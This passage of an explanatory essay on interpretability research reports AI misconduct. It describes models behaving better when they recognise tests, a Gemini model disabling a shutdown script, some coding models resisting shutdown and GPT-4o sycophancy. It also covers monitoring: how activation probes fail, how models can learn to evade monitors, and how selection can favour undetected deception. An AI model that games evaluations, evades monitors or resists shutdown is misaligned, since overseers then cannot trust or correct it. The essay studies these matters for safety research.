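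This experiment is good evidence that the score of 0% depended partly on something these directions affect. That is a useful finding even without a known mechanism, because it gives developers a reason to distrust the test and build more realistic ones. Anthropic states that it does not yet understand the mechanism, and the experiment leaves several explanations open:

- The model may recognise a test and behave better as a result, perhaps only because the recognition reminds it of its principles.
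- A direction may combine test recognition with something else, such as ethical caution, and removing the caution may be what matters. Anthropic considers this less likely, because neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct.
- Steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. In one published example, the steered model deleted files without discussing whether it should.

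The remarks themselves may also affect the model's behavior. If saying "this looks like a test" makes the model more careful, steering could make it less careful just by suppressing that sentence. But in the example with the deleted files, the unsteered model refused without mentioning a test, so suppressing a remark can't be the whole explanation.

To see whether the features affect behaviour without steering, Anthropic tested whether their natural activity predicted misaligned actions. It ran each scenario ten times on an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often. The features predicted misaligned actions better than chance but only weakly, so they can explain at most a small part of the variation in behaviour.

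The 8% can't be treated as the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because steering puts the model in an artificial state that may differ from that of an ordinary model that takes a situation to be real. The effect also depended on the test. Steering raised the rate from zero to a few per cent of 50 cases in scenarios about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios very similar to the 100 in the table, so it may have learned to recognise that format in particular.

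*Tim Hua's Shortform* mentions training models to act differently when they are being evaluated. Such models could help researchers check the method, because they provide a known answer to compare with the effect of steering. The problem persists in newer models. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

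### How a correlation stops holding

**New inputs.** The linear probe for Gemini stopped working when the prompts became much longer. Developers can test for a change like this once they have thought of it. It is harder to prepare for attackers, who deliberately look for inputs that a monitor misses and can adapt to it. Kramár and colleagues concede that their improvements do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

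A probe fitted to one model's activations can fail after an update, because the update can move the information the probe reads. Suppose a layer computes (z, 0), where z is the property of interest, and the probe reads the first number. After further training, the layer computes (0, z), and later layers adjust so that every output stays the same. The probe now reads 0 for every input, but no test of the model's behaviour would reveal the change. Real updates are usually less drastic, but *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* treats monitors that become unreliable after an update as a separate problem.

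Developers can refit the probe or check that it still works. When Anthropic applied one sparse autoencoder to several versions of Sonnet 4.5, it first confirmed that the reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed about the same. This check is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that each feature still matches its label.

Suppose the company with the toy network wants fewer messages about weapons, and it penalises the network during training whenever h2 is on. The easiest way for the network to avoid the penalty is to stop computing h2. The network still refuses the same messages, and users send as many about weapons as before, but h2 now reads zero. Optimising a signal produces whatever change is easiest, which need not affect the behaviour if the behaviour doesn't depend on the signal.

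*Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) cites research in which language models learned during reinforcement learning to evade some monitors that read their activations. Rewarding a model for written reasoning that looks harmless creates the same pressure to evade monitoring.

A signal with a causal role is harder to separate from the behaviour. If the company penalised h1 instead, the network could not switch it off without changing its refusals. But training could build another route from a to the output and leave h1 unused, so a signal that has a causal role at one point in training may lose that role later.

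Selecting models by a signal has a similar effect to training on it. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest score on a deception probe, she favours versions that deceive less, but also versions whose deception the probe does not detect. A developer who wants an independent final check therefore has to keep at least one probe out of both training and selection.

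## What has the search for mechanisms delivered, and is it worth its cost?

A developer who knew how a model produces a behaviour could check whether a signal is still part of that process after an update or more training. Researchers have explained only a few networks in this way, and the most complete explanation is of a network that can only add.

### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with about 230,000 weights to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 and 20 give 7. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised them, but it got the remaining pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

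The network treats each number as a position on a clock face with 113 hours. Adding b to a means turning the hand b hours further, and a hand that goes past 112 returns to 0 by itself. Let w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k, the frequency, is how often the hand goes round as the number runs from 0 to 113. The network then does the following:

1. It turns a and b into the cosines and sines of wa and wb.
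2. Its attention heads and MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of w(a + b). For the cosine, the rule is cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. But the network adds the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

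Nanda and colleagues noticed these waves in the weights and activations. They then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured its loss, the error that training is meant to reduce.

| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with formulas that use one frequency each | Rises by 3%, accuracy unchanged |
| Keep only the waves for a + b in those formulas | Falls by 77% |
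| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the output | Falls by 70% |
| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the output | Rises significantly |
| Remove the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines from the MLP to the output | Rises until the network does worse than guessing |

The original loss was only 0.00000024, so the changes in the first three rows are tiny. Even so, removing what the explanation covers made the network useless, while removing the rest did no harm. Few claims about a mechanism have better support. The explanation is still incomplete, because 79 neurons did not fit a single frequency well.

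The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues see that the network was building the mechanism well before its answers to new pairs improved. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the loss hardly changed on either the training pairs or the new ones. But over the same period, the loss calculated with only the five frequencies began to fall, and the loss on the training pairs calculated without them rose. Calculating these measures required knowing which frequencies the finished network would use, and the researchers concede that they could not have predicted when the improvement would come.

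Other networks may add differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same task, and that networks without attention use far more frequencies than transformers.

Multiplication with remainders seemed to work in a messier way, because earlier analyses found every frequency in the weights. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that those analyses used the wrong mathematical tool. When the divisor is prime, every nonzero remainder is the remainder of a power of one particular number. If the divisor is 7, that number can be 3. Dividing 3² by 7 leaves 2 and dividing 3³ leaves 6, so 2 × 6 leaves the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5. A network can therefore multiply by adding exponents, and when the paper sorts the numbers by exponent, the weights again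 show a few clean frequencies. This is encouraging because it suggests that a network can look uninterpretable only because of how people analyse it. But someone had to know the right piece of mathematics, and nobody has an equivalent for most of what a language model does.

### Tracing one prompt through a large model

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for studying models whose algorithms nobody could guess in advance. *Circuit Tracing* builds a replacement model by swapping the MLPs for a more readable component called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder has many features, only a few of which are active at once. But it learns to imitate what the MLPs do to their input, while a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a single activation.

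The features don't fully reproduce the MLPs' output, so the method adds error nodes to represent the missing part. For one prompt, it then computes the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on every later feature and on the output. These effects form an attribution graph. If a late feature receives a total input of 5, with 3 from labelled features and 2 from error nodes, the graph accounts for 60% of that input, and the meaning of the other 40% is unknown.

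The graph describes the replacement model, which could compute the same output differently from the original model, so researchers check the graph by intervening. *circuit-tracer*, an open tool for making such graphs, lets a user set features to chosen values and see whether the model's output changes as expected. As with sparse autoencoders, a successful edit doesn't prove that the feature is one of the model's own variables.

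Anthropic tried the method on an 18-layer model and then on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits, an example Willison (2025) highlighted on his blog. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features.

Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The estimate depends on their own judgement and choice of prompts, and even a successful graph contains error nodes, so it doesn't show that the method explains a quarter of what Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Still, no one has reported a better result for tracing whole computations in a commercial model.

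### Networks trained to have few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, point out further problems with attribution graphs. The original method doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. The connections between features are so noisy across prompts that researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt. More fundamentally, the circuits may partly reflect the features researchers chose to describe them with.

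Their team at OpenAI avoided this problem by training models to be simple from the start. The models are small transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, until the sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others.

They then wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right continuation. To remove a part, they replaced its activation with its average over the training text (mean ablation). The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. Removing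 only the circuit's parts from the full model severely damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the researchers also explained three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They picked tasks whose circuits looked simple.

| Task | Parts in the explanation | Connections between these parts and the rest of the network |
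|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the right quotation mark | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Close a flat or a nested list | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts that the explanation leaves out |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |

An attention channel is one entry in the vectors an attention head uses to compare positions or copy information between them. In the first circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value.

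The second circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested from the share of tokens that open a bracket. Suppose the threshold for "nested" is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a nested list with two open brackets has a share of 0.2 and a flat list with one has 0.1, so the circuit classifies both correctly. But if the nested list goes on for 40 tokens, its share drops to 0.05 and the circuit classifies it as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit, then found it in the full model and in ordinary models of similar ability. They could also make the full model close a flat list as if it were nested by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

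These predictions are among the best evidence that a mechanistic explanation can reveal something new. The error follows from the circuit, but it occurs on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit, and in models whose internals the researchers had not studied.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. The researchers have not managed to scale these models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they consider it infeasible to build or fully explain a frontier model this way.

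They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate between its activations and those of an ordinary four-layer model. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and carried the change over to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The results show that the researchers could control the ordinary model, but not that it contains the same circuit.

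All three hand-made explanations start from a task, so they could miss other functions of the same weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore tries to explain weights one at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, and that this is not true of ordinary models.

### Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

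Neel Nanda did most of the work on the addition network. In December 2025, he and his interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that they had stopped aiming for near-complete reverse-engineering. They think that goal is far off, that incomplete understanding has already proved useful, and that very capable AI may arrive before a slower programme produces useful results.

The results so far support the team's view that the goal is far off. The complete explanation covers a tiny network with one task, the sparse circuits cover simple choices in small models, and the graphs of a commercial model give no satisfying account of most prompts. These results do not show that the goal is unreachable, and the team does not claim that it is. It wants reverse-engineering to be one line of research among several.

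The team changed direction largely because of its own experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged new designs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The designs improved on this measure, but the researchers could not say what a better score would allow anyone to do. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected probes on sparse features to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but the probes mostly did not. Their complaint about the metrics is well founded, since partly random dictionaries have scored nearly as well as trained ones on several standard tests.

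They now recommend choosing a proxy task, something researchers can measure on today's models that should improve only if they are getting closer to a goal they care about. Their main example is steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to behave as if it were not being tested. A proxy task can also test understanding, for example by having researchers predict what an intervention will do before they try it. They would therefore accept the prediction about long lists as a success, although they doubt that findings in such small models reveal much about frontier models.

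They also advise trying the simplest methods first, and cite an investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example. The model was solving a series of maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down partway through. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. It looked like the model was protecting itself, but when the researchers read its written reasoning, the model seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. Once they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

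This finding didn't require identifying a circuit. The experiment is good evidence that the conflict between the instructions contributed to the behaviour, but weaker evidence about how the model would act in a conflict that nobody had thought to resolve. Some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified prompt, so the explanation doesn't hold for every model.

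Scores on a proxy can also improve without any progress towards the goal. A lie detector might get a perfect score by catching models that write down their intention to lie, yet miss all those that lie without writing it down. Nanda's team acknowledges this danger and advises researchers to check regularly for ways a proxy could mislead them, but offers no general method for noticing when a proxy has stopped being useful.

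### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, defended the ambitious programme in reply. He argues first that understanding how a model works can distinguish between hypotheses that observing its behaviour can't. For example, a model that shares its developers' aims might give the same answers on every test as one that only pretends to share them until it has more freedom.

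The logic is sound, but the argument also assumes that mechanistic methods can tell the two models apart. Small-scale empirical evidence supports this assumption. On short lists, a model that counts open brackets and one that averages them behave alike, but researchers could tell from the circuit which kind they had. No one has yet used a fully understood circuit to do the same for deception.

Gao's second argument is that understanding should remain useful when future systems differ from today's, whereas a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. This depends on how often mechanisms recur across models, and the evidence is mixed. The error on long lists appeared in both sparse and ordinary models, and Gao and colleagues found that mostly the same tokens are hard for both. But networks can learn different circuits for modular addition when training settings change.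 A new design such as the looped transformer in GPT-6 Astra might also need its own explanations.

He also argues that researchers in the ambitious programme can measure their progress. They can replace a feature's activations with those its explanation predicts, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and see how much performance the model loses. He says every explanation currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He sees this as room for improvement.

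To show progress, Gao compares the sparse circuits with GPT-2's circuit for completing names. The GPT-2 circuit contains 26 whole attention heads and leaves out the MLPs, whereas a sparse circuit for a task of roughly similar difficulty needs only a handful of neurons and attention channels. The comparison favors the newer work, because OpenAI trained the sparse model to have simple circuits, while GPT-2 was an existing model. Gao admits that this makes the two harder to compare, but expects that his team's methods can be extended to existing models. So far, the evidence for that is the two experiments with bridges.

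Nanda's complaint about sparse autoencoders could apply here too, since a better faithfulness score doesn't show what people will be able to do with the explanation. But faithfulness is closer to the ambitious programme's goal than reconstruction error is, because a strict faithfulness test directly checks whether an explanation describes the computation correctly.

A reader of Gao's essay objected that full understanding is unattainable because a capable model contains more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Gao could reply that a person needs only enough time to answer each question separately. But being certain of even one answer would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes it. Gao could settle for an answer that is very probably right, but the reader has become less hopeful about that too, because models compensate for missing parts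 and contain attention heads that work against the right answer. If the aim is only a more reliable answer, the reader sees little reason to distinguish it from the pragmatic programme.

The first part of the objection is hard to dispute if "full understanding" means that one person could answer any question about a model with certainty. The claim about probable answers is empirical. The hydra effect and the negative name mover heads are examples of the problem, but researchers found both through mechanistic work and can now design experiments that account for them. The objection therefore counts against the stated goal more than against the work, and the reader supports most of the research that Gao wants to see.

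### When success on a proxy carries over

Nanda's team cannot test future models, so it has to assume that what works on a proxy task will also work on those models. Joshi and colleagues argue that this assumption brings back the problem of identifiability, which the pragmatic programme was meant to avoid. Success on a proxy task carries over to the real goal only if it rules out rival explanations that would fail there.

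As evidence, they cite probes on sparse features that did worse on unfamiliar inputs. Nanda's team uses similar results to argue for less work on sparse autoencoders. Joshi and colleagues attribute the failure to training data that did not determine which features should generalise, and they propose improving how researchers constrain and evaluate sparse autoencoders.

The example supports their argument less than they suggest. Ordinary logistic regression had no guarantee of identifiability either, yet it often held up better than the sparse probes under the same distribution shift. Lack of identifiability can explain why a method might fail, but it doesn't explain why the sparse probes often did worse than logistic regression here.

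Whether identified variables carry over better to new settings is an empirical question. Joshi and colleagues list edits that stopped working when someone reworded the prompt and steering vectors that misbehaved on unfamiliar inputs. These cases show that success in one setting doesn't guarantee success in another. Showing that identifiability would prevent such failures would require comparing methods with and without it under the same shift. The closest result comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that features with a causal role predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than other features did, which favours Joshi and colleagues' view.

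Their requirement is also less demanding than it first appears, because it depends on the task. To classify inputs, researchers only need a description of the activations that keeps the classes separable by a linear rule. To steer a model, they may only need to find the group of directions that belongs to a concept, without telling those directions apart. To edit a single fact, they need the individual variables. A pragmatic researcher could accept all of this as advice on choosing proxy tasks, and would include inputs for which the likely explanations predict different results.

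### Is the approach mistaken, or only young?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the field should never have invested so heavily in mechanisms. He left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems for AI safety, and he thinks Google DeepMind's change of direction was foreseeable. In May 2025, he and Laura Hiscott published an article calling the mechanistic programme a misguided quest. They argue that complex systems rarely reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and that researchers should start from a model's high-level representations and work down. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites the article but continues the mechanistic programme.

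The empirical premise is that a faithful explanation of a capable model would be too long to help anyone. Gao and colleagues write that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply, and that even in the best case their own method would produce enormous circuits for complex behaviour. They also note that an earlier method, which built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, needed thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. However, the results on multiplication show that an explanation may become much shorter when someone finds the right way to describe the computation. The evidence so far comes from simple tasks, where short explanations are most likely to exist, so it can't establish how long explanations of large models would be.

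Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers several such objections. He points out that people built neural networks and can inspect them completely, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study without giving up. This is a good reason to expect better experiments but a weaker reason to expect short explanations, since a system we can inspect completely may still be complex.

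Potts also disputes the claim that interpretability hasn't improved AI. He says, for example, that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers, and that research on causal abstraction improved steering. His definition of interpretability includes informal studies of how networks learn, such as the work that led to better ways of encoding word positions. A definition this broad makes it easy to show that interpretability has been useful, but harder to tell how much of the benefit came from working out mechanisms.

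Potts concedes that he has no success story to offer on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely mostly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to become inadequate as the stakes rise.

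Potts wrote this in August 2025. Since then, Google and Anthropic have reported on their misuse probes, and Anthropic has also reported on steering Sonnet 4.5. The probes and the steering are both contributions to safety from research on model internals. But neither depends on a worked-out mechanism, so they strengthen the case for Nanda's approach more than the case for Gao's.

### Handing the work to AI systems

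Jacob Steinhardt thinks both sides are partly right. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, he credits the pragmatic programme with testing its ideas on real behaviour, and the ambitious one with recognising that networks combine many small steps and that a good explanation should use this structure. He proposes training AI assistants to understand other models. Developers would give the assistant a task that it can do well only if it has learned something about a model's internals, such as predicting the results of interventions, and then find a way to extract that knowledge in a form people can use.

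He gives the predictive concept decoder as an example. One part of it compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts. Another part receives only this list and uses it to predict the model's behaviour or answer a user's questions about it. Because all the information passes through the list, people can inspect what the answers are based on.

Steinhardt's plan assumes that an assistant trained on enough data will come to understand the model it studies. But an assistant that learned to predict the toy network's refusals from its activations might rely on h2. It would help to train the assistant to predict the results of interventions, which is one of the tasks Steinhardt suggests. The assistant in his example, however, learns from observation alone, using pairs of activations and outputs.

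Barez and colleagues list automated interpretability as one of six directions for the field, alongside the pragmatic and ambitious ones. They propose guardrails for it and recommend combining it with human analysis. Gao and colleagues also expect to need automation for large circuits, and they suggest that sparse models could give AI systems simpler parts to work with. AI agents can already carry out some model audits by themselves, which Nanda's team sees as a sign of progress.

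The pace of AI progress affects all these plans. OpenAI hopes to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and developers have long since moved to newer models than Claude 3.5 Haiku. If explaining a model takes longer than the model stays in use, the explanation is worth the effort only if the same mechanism appears in later models. This favours quick methods, but rapid change can also make proxies obsolete. For example, designs like Astra's may make monitors that read written reasoning obsolete.

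Faster progress could also make mechanisms much quicker to find, if AI systems become able to do in minutes what took OpenAI's researchers a day per circuit. People could check the results the same way they would check a circuit found by a person. They could ablate the parts the system identifies, predict what the model will do on new inputs, and test the explanation against rival explanations.
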